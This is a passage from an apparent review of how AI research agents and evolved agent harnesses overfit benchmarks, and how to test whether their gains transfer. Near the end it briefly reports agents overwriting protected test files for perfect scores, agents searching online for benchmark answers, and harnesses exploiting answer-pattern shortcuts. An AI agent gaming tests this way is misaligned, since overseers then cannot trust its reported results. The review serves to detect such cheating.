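Research agents in Kaggle competitions, where participants build models to predict hidden data, appeared to overfit much more. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing an agent's final submission by validation score with choosing it by test score. According to the summary in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing by test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

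This difference probably overstates the problem. A submission chosen by its test score benefits from luck on the test set, so nobody could obtain the whole gain without using test scores. A tiny improvement in a model can also be enough to cross the threshold for a medal. *Winning by Peeking* made a similar comparison using accuracy and found a difference of only 0.27 points.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, then examined the cause. In the earlier set-up, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. The new system splits the labelled data once. Agents train on 80%, a separate program scores every candidate on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. The agents see their scores but not the hidden labels.

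They ran their system with and without this procedure on 30 competitions. The table shows how high the submissions would have ranked among the human competitors, where 100 is first place.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-reported scores, the agents stopped improving after the first day. With hidden evaluation, they kept improving.

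In the crucial test, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final submission using the same 10% of the data that had guided the search. The agents' results on the real test set kept improving, although they should have got worse over time if the agents had been memorising that data. Choosing with the untouched 10% instead made little difference. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation, caused the earlier decline.

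The conclusion fits the formula for related designs. When each candidate has its own random split of the data, some get luckier splits than others, and the search picks the luckiest. When all candidates face the same examples, they share much of that luck, so it cancels out in the comparison. Picking lucky scores causes score inflation even without memorisation. The study therefore mainly changes the explanation for the earlier results, and the warning still largely applies.

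The experiment also can't show which part of the new procedure helped, because the labels, the splits and the scoring all changed at once. For example, Hambardzumyan and colleagues mention bugs in agents' own evaluation code that produced perfect scores. A separate scoring program would prevent those bugs even if every agent still used its own split.

In another controlled comparison, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research agents with GPT-5.4 on 18 machine learning tasks and hid the test data from them. On a scale where 1 is roughly the distance between the worst and best possible results, the agents improved their test results by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Their validation and test improvements differed by a moderate 0.025 to 0.045. These gaps include differences in both directions, so the net inflation was probably smaller.

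### An inflated score or a worse design

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the search chose badly, just as a uniformly generous judge can still rank outputs correctly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore separate the gap between validation and test results from a more harmful effect that they call overtuning. It occurs when a search replaces a good choice with one that scores better on validation data but is truly worse. They define it as

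overtuning = test error of the current choice − lowest test error among the choices the search has held so far

They then divide this by the largest improvement any of those choices made over the starting point. A result of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of its possible progress. A result above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting point.

Schneider and colleagues calculated overtuning for published searches over the settings of machine learning models, leaving out runs with almost no improvement to lose. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% ended up worse than they started. The rates varied between collections of experiments, from almost none to more than half of the runs.

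In the collection studied most closely, the odds of overtuning were about half as high for datasets with 5,000 examples as for those with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits, lowered the odds by 38% compared with a single split. The odds rose with longer searches but levelled off.

Inflated scores and bad choices are also separate problems in loops that rewrite prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tests GEPA, a prompt optimiser that keeps the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation problems on a question classification task, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 problems, the reported gain was close to the real one, but the resulting prompt was no better. On a second task, sorting banking questions by topic, the reported gain with 16 problems was 18.8 points and the real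 gain was 1.2.

Using few problems can also lead the search to choose a worse instruction. When a Qwen model refined an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 problems produced reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the same two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. With 256 problems, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8. These figures come from only four runs each, so the real gains are uncertain, but the difference between reported and real gains is large.

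In the same paper, scoring the starting version and the final one on 64 new problems removed the average inflation and reduced the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Statistical methods can also correct for selection when a search reuses benchmark questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly holds out part of the benchmark and scores the selected prompts on it. In a test on maths questions, its average error was less than 0.1 points. These methods correct the reported score but don't improve the version that the search selected.

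### What explains the different results

The number of labelled examples and the agents' access to them explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

| Experiment | Labelled examples that guided the choice | What the agent saw of them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | 5,000 or more | Only the score | Little overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, deliberate overfitting | 200 to 5,000 for most tasks | Examples and labels | Large gaps at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
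| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, hidden evaluation | A fixed 10% of the labelled data | Only the score | Steady improvement |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, self-reported scores | Splits made by the agents | Examples and labels | No progress after a day |
| *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, main experiment | 16 | Only the score | Inflation of 13 to 20 points |
| The same experiment with a larger set | 256 | Only the score | Inflation of 1 to 5 points |

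Hiding the scored examples from the model that rewrites the instructions isn't enough to prevent inflated scores. In the loops with 16 problems, that model learned from mistakes on a separate set of problems, and the scores were still badly inflated. A large validation set isn't enough either if the agent can read the labels. In Bertran and colleagues' tests of deliberate overfitting, some tasks kept their full validation sets, and the agents trained on them.

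The size of the noise is consistent with this pattern. For a classifier that is 94% accurate, the standard error with 5,000 examples is about 0.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good classifiers would score less than one point above its true accuracy. For workflows that solve half of 45 tasks, the same calculation gives an inflation of about 17 points.

Searching for a workflow differs in some ways from the searches in which Schneider and colleagues found overtuning. Their searches never read the labels directly, and the amount of overtuning depended on the type of model, the measure of success and the size of the dataset. Training a classifier also differs from writing a workflow, where a single sentence in a prompt can contain the answer to a problem.

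Searches over agent designs often use few problems and give the model running the search a lot of information about them. AFlow's meta-agent, for example, sees the correct answers to its validation set, which had only about 33 problems for HumanEval. The reassuring results come from much larger datasets with hidden labels, so they are weak evidence about whether a winning score from one of these searches is accurate.

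## Testing whether a design carries over to new tasks

Testing a design on fresh problems from the same source shows whether the search inflated its score, but not how well the design will work for people whose problems, tools or models differ from those in the search.

Take a workflow that a search tuned on counting questions like the one about multiples of 2 and 5. Several things could change afterwards:

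- The problems could be new ones of the same kind, such as counting the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 7.
- The wording could change, for example by turning the question into a story about lockers.
- The task family could change from counting to geometry.
- The checker could have a web search instead of a Python interpreter.
- A different model could play the agents.

A design needs a separate test for each kind of change, such as different numbers, a different model or a different subject. For example, a reminder to add back numbers that the solver subtracted twice would help in a counting problem with divisors 3 and 7, and probably with a different model, but it would be useless in geometry.

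Systems such as MAS-ZERO design a workflow for each problem and don't reuse it, so there is no workflow to test on new tasks. Only the design loop carries over, with its prompts, building blocks, number of rounds and selection rule. Developers can test the loop by keeping all of these unchanged and running it on a benchmark they never used during development.

### A separate test on 34 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether a harness carries over to new problems of the same kind by splitting Terminal-Bench 2.1 into three sets. They evolved the harness on 45 tasks with unit test results as feedback, used 10 others to choose a version, and ran that version on the remaining 34.

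| Success on the 34 test tasks (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 63.3 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 63.2 |
| Evolved harness | 64.5 | 72.1 | 53.0 | 63.2 |

Each score averages two runs, so one attempt changes it by about 1.5 points. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini therefore changed by the equivalent of about one attempt each.

A single score on 34 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, but comparing two harnesses on the same tasks is more precise. Let q be the share of tasks on which the two harnesses get different results in one pair of runs. If neither is better overall, the standard error of the difference is

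√(q / (n × r))

where n is the number of tasks and r the number of paired runs per task. Here n is 34 and r is 6, for two runs with each of three models. If q is 20%, which is only a guess, the standard error is 3.1 points, and a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The formula also treats the six pairs as independent. If a harness tended to help or hurt all three models on the same tasks, the interval would be closer to 11 points either way.

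The experiment therefore makes a gain of 15 points very unlikely, but it can't rule out an average gain of 6 points, or perhaps even 10.

Wang and colleagues contrast the flat result with the gains on tasks used in the search, and conclude that evolution is prone to severe overfitting. But even when they searched and scored on all 89 tasks, average success rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. If all 2.1 points had carried over, a test on 34 tasks would probably not have detected the gain. By the same formula, detecting it would take about 300 tasks.

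The small validation set could also explain the flat result. One run on 10 tasks gives a score with a standard error of about 15 points, so the choice among versions was close to random. Choosing a poor version by chance is different from overfitting. Evidence of overfitting would be a clear advantage for the evolved harness on the 45 search tasks that disappeared on the 34 test tasks, but the results table gives only the test scores.

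### The case for searching and testing on the same tasks

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a search in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and full records of all earlier harnesses before it writes a new one. For Terminal-Bench 2, they used the same 89 tasks to run the search and to report results. They argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive that a separate split would weaken the search signal, and that developers of rival agents also tune them on the benchmark. *Task-CoEvolve* makes the same argument about the search signal.

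Splitting a benchmark can leave few tasks for validation, as in the previous experiment, which had only 10. Lee and colleagues call their search a "discovery problem", meaning that the goal is to find a harness that does well on this particular benchmark. That goal doesn't require a split, but the search then has to beat simpler methods given the same budget, which evolution failed to do in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

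Showing that the harness is better for terminal work in general requires testing it on new tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness found by the search scored 76.4%, and Terminus-KIRA, a hand-made harness that the search started from, scored 74.7%. The difference is about one and a half tasks. A typical search in the paper tries around 60 harnesses, and the best of them could easily lead by this much through luck.

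To check for overfitting, Lee and colleagues read the evolved harnesses and searched them for text from specific tasks. This should catch a copied file name or answer, but it can't catch a general setting, such as a time limit, that happens to suit these 89 tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses the same search method with separate validation and test sets. It selects a harness by its validation performance, then runs that harness and the initial one repeatedly on the same test set.

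For one comparison, *Task-CoEvolve* ran a search that scored harnesses on the same 18 tasks throughout, and then scored the winning harness on all 89 tasks. This comes close to a transfer test, although it was not intended as one.

| Success on all 89 tasks (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two starting harnesses | 52.8 | 34.8 |
| Search on 18 fixed tasks | 55.1 | 39.3 |
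| Search on all 89 tasks | 62.9 | 42.7 |

The search on 18 tasks led to two more solved tasks with one model and four more with the other, and all of these could be among the 18 used in the search. The search on all 89 tasks led to nine and seven more, respectively. This difference could mean that much of the gain applied only to the tasks in the search. But 18 tasks also give a weaker signal for finding a good harness, and each result comes from only one search.

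### Moving a finished harness to another benchmark

Developers who need every task for the search can test the result on a different benchmark. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, using the evolution method that Wang and colleagues later tested in a reduced form. They started with a harness that had a single command-line tool and evolved it for ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then ran the evolved harness unchanged on the 500 software repairs of SWE-Bench Verified.

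The evolved harness solved 75.6% of the 500 repair tasks there, compared with 75.2% for the initial harness. That is a gain of 0.4 points, or two repairs, compared with 7.3 points on the search tasks, and it is not good evidence that the harness made the agent more successful on new tasks. The reduction in token use carried over better. The evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens overall, and fewer in each of the seven code repositories that the paper lists separately.

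Lin and colleagues also ran the finished harness with other models on the original 89 tasks. Success rose by 5.1 to 10.1 points with three models from other companies, and by 2.3 points with GPT-5.4 at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting. These gains are less likely to be due to luck than the original score. But they don't show whether the harness contains general engineering knowledge or notes about these 89 tasks, because such notes would help any model. The smaller gains with GPT-5.4 may also reflect tailoring, since the researchers acknowledge that evolution had fitted the time and step limits to one reasoning setting.

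To find out where the gain came from, they inserted each evolved part into the initial harness on its own:

| Harness | Success on the 89 search tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Initial | 69.7 |
| With the evolved memory | 75.3 |
| With the evolved tools | 73.0 |
| With the evolved middleware (code that controls each run) | 71.9 |
| With the evolved system prompt | 67.4 |
| With all evolved parts | 77.0 |

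The researchers conclude that factual structure carries over to new tasks and models, while strategy written as prose does not. The experiment doesn't test this, because it uses the search tasks and the original model. A direct test would insert each part into the initial harness and run it on SWE-Bench Verified. The distinction between structure and prose is also not entirely clear, because the evolved memory consists of 12 lessons written for the agent to read. The evolved system prompt lowers the score by only two tasks, and the researchers suggest that its advice depended on the other evolved parts.

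In every round, the meta-agent also predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. About 34% of the predicted fixes happened, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. Only 12% of the predicted failures happened, about twice the random rate. Since the meta-agent predicted damage poorly on tasks it had already studied, it will probably do no better on tasks it has never seen.

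### Olympiad problems and unseen datasets

Lee and colleagues also report two experiments with separate test data, which give better evidence of transfer than their Terminal-Bench result does. In one, the harness retrieved worked solutions from a collection of at least 500,000 problems and showed them to the model. The search compared 109 harnesses on 250 olympiad-level problems, with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver. The researchers then tested the best harness on 200 new problems with five models.

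Average accuracy rose from 34.1% without retrieval to 38.8%, a gain of 4.7 points. The paper calls all five models held-out, but GPT-OSS-20B had taken part in the search. This doesn't weaken the result, since the other four models gained slightly more on average, about 5 points.

The choice of baseline matters more. BM25, a standard keyword search that needs no evolution, scored 37.5%, so ordinary retrieval accounts for 3.4 points of the 4.7-point gain. The evolved retrieval policy adds the other 1.3 points, which is fewer than three problems out of 200. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval helps several models, but not that evolving the harness helps them.

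The other experiment is on text classification. The harness receives labelled examples one at a time and determines what to store and what to show the model. The researchers used three datasets in the search, on criminal charges, diseases and chemical reactions, and then tried the chosen harness on nine other datasets.

| Average accuracy (%) | Test parts of the three search datasets | Nine unseen datasets |
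|---|---|---|
| No examples | 27.4 | 67.0 |
| 32 examples in the prompt | 35.4 | 69.6 |
| ACE, a hand-designed method that builds up notes | 40.9 | 70.2 |
| Evolved harness | 48.6 | 73.1 |

The evolved harness still led ACE by 2.9 points, down from 7.7, and had the best or joint best score on six of the nine datasets. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that an evolved design can work on unfamiliar data. But all nine datasets are classification tasks with labelled examples, so the test didn't cover other kinds of work.

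*Task-CoEvolve* uses the same three search datasets to examine how the choice of search tasks affects transfer. Its method favours questions on which earlier harnesses disagreed. A question's weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of past attempts that succeeded. This value is largest when p is 50% and zero when all attempts succeeded or all failed. The method also gives extra weight to questions with few past attempts, then corrects each harness's score for the uneven selection. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions, averaged over three searches.

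| Questions used in each round | 8 of 130 | 26 of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones every time | 45.2 | 47.2 |
| A new random selection | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| A new selection that favours disagreement | 47.6 | 49.3 |

A search that used all 130 questions every time scored 48.6, and the better of the two starting harnesses scored 41.6. So every version of the search found changes that helped on new questions. Reusing the same small set gave the worst results, probably because the search kept changes that suited those few questions. The best version beat the full search by 0.7 points, which is no larger than the variation between searches.

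### Reusing the structure of a workflow

A system can reuse what earlier searches have in common instead of reusing a finished design. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* that AFlow's searches kept finding similar workflows within each domain. Maths workflows mostly sample several solutions and verify them, while coding workflows run the code and retry after errors.

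SWIFT compares good and bad workflows from past searches. From these it extracts "output contracts", which specify the format of each answer, and rules for combining steps. For a new task, a model reads a short description of the task, the contracts and rules, and some example workflows from other tasks, then writes a complete workflow in one pass. SWIFT gives the model no data, errors or workflows from the target task.

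With GPT-4o-mini, SWIFT averaged 85.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow. Du and colleagues took the AFlow scores from another paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the lead. The target tasks are also closely related to some of the source tasks. For example, when the system writes a workflow for the school maths problems in GSM8K, it can still learn from MATH.

On four further benchmarks, the gains over a single plain call, which is a weak baseline, ranged from 2.7 points on BigCodeBench to 27 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions.

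The most useful experiment changed what the model saw before it wrote a workflow:

| Information shown to the model | MATH | MBPP (coding) | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 55.1 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| No output contracts | 50.4 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| Random names for the steps | 49.6 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Example workflows from the wrong domain | 47.7 | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| No example workflows | 2.5 | 72.4 | 62.7 |

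With examples from the wrong domain, the workflows did about as well on MATH and MBPP as a single plain call (46.3% and 71.8%). Random names lowered the scores less, which suggests that the model learned much from how the steps were connected. Without examples, the MATH score is so low that the workflows must have failed for some reason other than bad mathematics, such as the format of their answers.

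The workflows also improved accuracy in 16 of 18 benchmark-model combinations when Grok, Qwen and Gemma models ran them. The larger exception was Gemma-3-12B on MATH, where accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.4%. Du and colleagues suspect that the model could not follow instructions reliably through so many steps. They also describe a letter-counting puzzle where SWIFT attempted a numerical calculation because of its maths examples.

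*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* uses a much larger collection: all 28,568 working designs from the researchers' AFlow searches, including the bad ones. The researchers used a program to find features of the code and prompts that predicted a design's score. They checked its findings on 15.6% of the data, which they had reserved by setting aside whole searches. In the table, an effect counts as clear if its 95% interval excludes zero.

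| Feature of the workflow | Median difference in reserved searches (points) | Puzzles with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with solvers that work alone before one agent combines their answers | −4.5 | 4 of 12 |
| Agents take turns adding to a shared document | +13.5 | 6 of 10 |
| Prompts are longer than the median | +11.8 | 6 of 13 |
| Prompts have more slots for the problem and earlier outputs | +5.9 | 7 of 13 |

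These effects appeared again in new searches, but those searches used the same puzzles and the same 20 examples at each difficulty level. The study therefore doesn't test transfer to new puzzles. It also excluded half of the 26 puzzles because the features could not predict scores on them well enough.

The comparisons aren't controlled experiments either, because the meta-agent chose which features to combine. For example, longer prompts may be more common in workflows it had already refined several times. The researchers don't claim that length causes the improvement. Workflows with a shared document also cost about twice as much as debates, so extra computation may explain some of their lead. These patterns are good candidates for a first design, but they need to be tested on the new task.

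### Large gains on Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well models improve a harness. It has 160 validation tasks, which the meta-agent can use throughout the search, and 448 evaluation tasks for testing the final harness. Both sets come from the same five benchmarks, which cover web research, office work and general agent tasks.

The researchers wanted tasks whose scores respond to the quality of the harness. They evolved harnesses on 320 unrelated tasks, chose 12 that differed from one another, and ran each on 2,329 candidate tasks. They calculated the correlation between the 12 harnesses' scores on each candidate and their average scores on all the other tasks. They discarded tasks with a zero or negative correlation and grouped the rest by difficulty. They then took the most responsive tasks from each group and split them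 randomly between validation and evaluation.

This makes the two groups similar and gives the benchmark more power to detect improvements. It also means the gains will probably be larger than on ordinary tasks, because the harness barely affects performance on many of those.

All nine models that acted as meta-agents improved the initial harness on the evaluation tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the largest gain, 16.6 points:

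| Tasks | Initial harness | Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

About four-fifths of the overall gain comes from web research. The initial harness had only a command line and a way to submit an answer, and the meta-agent added tools to search the web and read pages. These tools can help with any research question, so it isn't surprising that they carried over. Anyone building a web research harness by hand would also include them, so the 16.6 points are a poor guide to how much a harness that already has the right tools would improve.

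The evaluation tasks are new problems from familiar benchmarks. The winning harness took advantage of this by giving each type of task its own instructions, with different rules for the two office benchmarks. Testing it on a sixth benchmark would show how much of the gain depends on sorting tasks this way.

Huang and colleagues also found that validation scores exceeded the final evaluation score for every model, by 0.3 to 7.8 points. Their validation figure is the best score so far, averaged over the rounds of a search. Part of the gap could come from luck in picking the best score, from evaluating the last harness instead of the best one, or from a difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. Each search ran only once, so small differences between meta-agents mean little.

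They also describe the evolved harnesses as transferable between models, but they seem to have run a new evolution for each model. That tests whether the loop transfers, not whether a finished harness does. In one of these runs, the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

### Rewording and new tools

In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the instructions to a workflow designer change but the task doesn't. They wrote five variants of each of 1,255 instructions. One variant paraphrased the original, and another added a harmless requirement. The other three replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped random words at increasing rates, up to 80%, while protecting the essential parts.

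They then compared the workflow for each variant with the workflow for the original. One of their two measures matches similar steps and counts how many appear in the same order. Suppose the original has four steps, the new workflow has five, and three match in order. The shares are 3/4 and 3/5, and the score is

2 × (3/4) × (3/5) / (3/4 + 3/5) ≈ 0.67

The other measure compares which steps depend on which. The table averages both.

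| Similarity of the workflows | Same wording | Paraphrase | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| ScoreFlow | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| RobustFlow | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

AFlow and ScoreFlow often produced different workflows even when the wording stayed the same. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by only 0.11 and 0.08, so causes other than wording account for much of the instability.

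A workflow can change without getting worse. Xu and colleagues trained RobustFlow to give similar instructions the same workflow, but greater consistency can come with lower accuracy. On the coding benchmark MBPP, workflows from their full training method solved 81.9% of problems and had a similarity of about 0.87, while those from a version trained only for correct answers solved 86.8% and had a similarity of about 0.51. Someone who plans to reuse a workflow needs a different test, which keeps the workflow fixed, rewords the problems and counts the correct answers.

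Evidence on new tools is thinner. *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to build workflows one edit at a time, while a separate model runs them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the trained designer can work with new building blocks and new models without retraining, because swapping either one doesn't change the form of the training objective. This shows that the parts fit together, but not that the designs will be good, since a designer that learned to rely on a code-running step may design badly without one.

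A reasonable workflow can fail because of the environment it runs in. In Du and colleagues' results on BigCodeBench, 71% of SWIFT's failures occurred because the computer lacked a software package that the program needed. A test in the old environment would not have revealed the problem.

### Conditions that favour transfer

| Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The new task needs the same kind of reasoning as the old ones | Wrong-domain examples lowered SWIFT's average by 8.4 points | Tested |
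| The search changes its tasks between rounds | New random selections gained 1.0 to 1.8 points in *Task-CoEvolve* | Tested, with three searches per version |
| The search uses more tasks | With a fixed set, 26 questions gave 2.0 points more than eight | Tested, but results with eight varied widely |
| The initial harness lacks a tool that the new tasks also need | Large gains in web research on Evo-Bench, small ones in office work | Inferred |
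| The new model can follow the design's instructions | Gemma's lower score on MATH | Inferred from one case |
| The gain comes from tools or memory instead of the system prompt | Lin and colleagues' separate parts, scored on the search tasks | Inferred |

Bertran and colleagues' compression test suggests that strategies that fit into a short summary carry over better, but applying this to workflows is a further inference.

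The lack of a web search tool in Evo-Bench's initial harness may explain much of the disagreement between Evo-Bench and Terminal-Bench. Such a tool helps with thousands of questions, whereas Terminal-Bench's initial harness already had the command line that most of its tasks require. But the two experiments also differ in their models, number of search tasks and choice of test tasks. Researchers could test this explanation by adding web tools to Evo-Bench's initial harness by hand and repeating the harness search. If the gain on the evaluation tasks mostly disappeared, the tools would account for most of it.

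## Planning an evaluation when labelled problems are few

People who adopt a design loop because they lack labels can often still collect a few dozen. Those labels are best used to test the whole procedure, including the choices its developers made before running it, because those choices can overfit a benchmark even when the loop itself uses no labels.

### What the developers already knew

Ke and colleagues banned new building blocks in MAS-ZERO because of "preliminary experiments". If those experiments used questions from AIME24 or GPQA, the ban may suit these benchmarks better than others. Their mention of the experiments isn't evidence that overfitting occurred, and two other choices make it less likely. Ke and colleagues used the same prompt template for every task, and they stopped at five rounds because the model's context had no room for more, rather than to raise scores.

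Ablations raise a similar question. Ke and colleagues compared their critique with an ensemble of critiques on the benchmarks they used for their main results. Such a comparison is harmless if developers have already chosen the final version, but not if the scores influence their choice.

Suppose developers try five prompts on 24 questions, and each has a true success rate of one third. If the errors are independent, the formula for score inflation implies that the highest-scoring prompt's score will be about 11 percentage points too high on average. With 166 questions and a success rate of one half, the average inflation is 4.5 points.

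An older robotics study shows what such choices can hide. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a model to follow household instructions in simulated rooms. They chose its design by its success in validation rooms it had not seen in training. They then submitted the model to a server that scored it in other rooms and accepted one submission a week.

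| Success rate (%) | Validation rooms | Hidden test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| ABP, a rival | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| LWIT, another rival | 9.7 | 8.4 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that their design choices overfitted the validation rooms. Luck may also have contributed, since retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed changed its success rate by about 3 points, more than its lead over ABP. They suspect such reversals are common but rarely published, because researchers who get a poor test result keep changing the model until the result improves.

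### Four levels of held-out data

How different the test problems should be depends on the claim. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, distinguish four levels of generality and counted how many of 17 agent benchmarks had suitable held-out data:

| The agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as US school maths | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
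| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after a website changes | Problems from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

A benchmark also passed if its developers only planned to add held-out data, but seven of the 17 had neither the data nor a stated plan to add it.

Their main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. An agent called STeP led its ranking with 35.8%, partly because its developers had written fixed routines for tasks in the benchmark. For example, STeP found a Reddit user's profile by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. The routines made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to automate known tasks, but the score is weak evidence of how well STeP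 would do on unfamiliar websites.

The same levels apply to a loop that designs a new workflow for every question. Testing the loop on new questions from one benchmark can support a claim about that kind of question, but a claim that it works on any problem requires tests in domains that its developers never used.

### How far newer benchmarks go

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found shortcomings in how all ten reported results. SWE-Lancer and BIRD kept a private test set, while Cybench and SWE-bench Verified had no measures against contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems. None of these four reported statistical significance.

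Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. *VERSE* (2026) points out that this practice is still common, but its own evaluation is much stricter, with 110 coding tasks for training, 50 for validation and 108 newer ones for testing. A second test set of 107 even newer tasks covers five programming languages, which meets the second level.

*DarwinX* (2026) meets the first level. It evolves a harness on 94 terminal tasks, freezes it and runs it once on 41 others from the same family. The harness solved 28 of them, or 68%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further by adding five benchmarks that the first stage of its search never used.

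The most general level is still the hardest to test. Li and colleagues built a benchmark that runs one agent on coding, search, tool use and reasoning, but they drew its tasks from public benchmarks that developers may already have tuned for. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) lists benchmarks that test whether a framework generalises as something the field still needs to create.

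### Shortcuts that the held-out problems share

Testing on held-out problems from the same benchmark can fail to detect a shortcut that works throughout it. *Bad Genius* (2026) explains that such a shortcut raises the score on both the search problems and the held-out problems, so comparing the two scores does not reveal the shortcut.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found a pattern in the answers to LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option saying this was the right answer all 21 times. Three different methods for evolving harnesses found this pattern. On the test set, one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 questions where this kind of option was right, but only 22 of the other 71.

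Ding and colleagues divide a harness's gain into three parts using two extra versions. One is the initial harness with as much computation as the evolved one. The other is the evolved harness with any detected shortcuts disabled. If S is a version's score, then

- gain from shortcuts = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)
- gain from extra computation = S(initial, more computation) − S(initial)
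- remaining gain = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(initial, more computation)

In one LiveMath experiment, the evolved harness answered 18 more of the 35 search questions correctly. Shortcuts accounted for 14 of these and extra computation for two, while the other two may be a real improvement. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person checks its findings, but they may miss some, so the real improvement is at most two questions.

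Across 21 experiments with a significant gain, shortcuts explained an average of 54% of the gain, and extra computation explained 14%. The 54% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because shortcuts explained about 85% of the gain on LiveMath and ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks) but only 3% on the other two. Choosing the harness by its validation score improved test results in 10 of 16 cases and worsened them in the other six.

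This check suits people with few labels because it reuses the same problems. Disabling a suspicious instruction and running the system again takes more computation but no new labelled answers.

### A procedure for a small evaluation

1. Freeze the loop, including its prompts, building blocks, number of rounds, selection rule, tools and model versions. Choose the main baseline and the number of problems at the same time.
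2. Reserve the labels for the final measurement. Draw the problems from the work the system is meant for, and store the answers where no agent can reach them.
3. Run the baselines on the same problems, with the same feedback and at least as much computation as the loop.
4. Run every system several times.
5. Compare the systems problem by problem.
6. Report every design tried, including the abandoned ones, and say which problems influenced each choice.

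If anyone changes the loop after seeing the results, the problems become a validation set, and the new version needs to be tested on unseen problems. Hidden scoring or one-bit feedback can keep a validation set useful for longer, but neither replaces the final test.

Storing the answers safely takes some care. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer could overwrite the test files inside a password-protected archive and get a perfect score without solving any task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps the agent being tested away from the test data and has a separate agent calculate the score. Reading the records of the runs can also reveal cheating. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) used a language model to inspect such records and found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

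The baselines should include an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, because many requests were impossible and for those the benchmark only checked that nothing had changed.

Published scores are a poor substitute for running the baselines. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) notes that agent frameworks, simulated users and scoring programs change within weeks, while a leaderboard collects results from many versions of them. The relevant scores may also not have been published. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses nearly 30,000 runs with 54 models, but many combinations of model, framework and benchmark are still missing because of the cost.

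### How many problems a comparison needs

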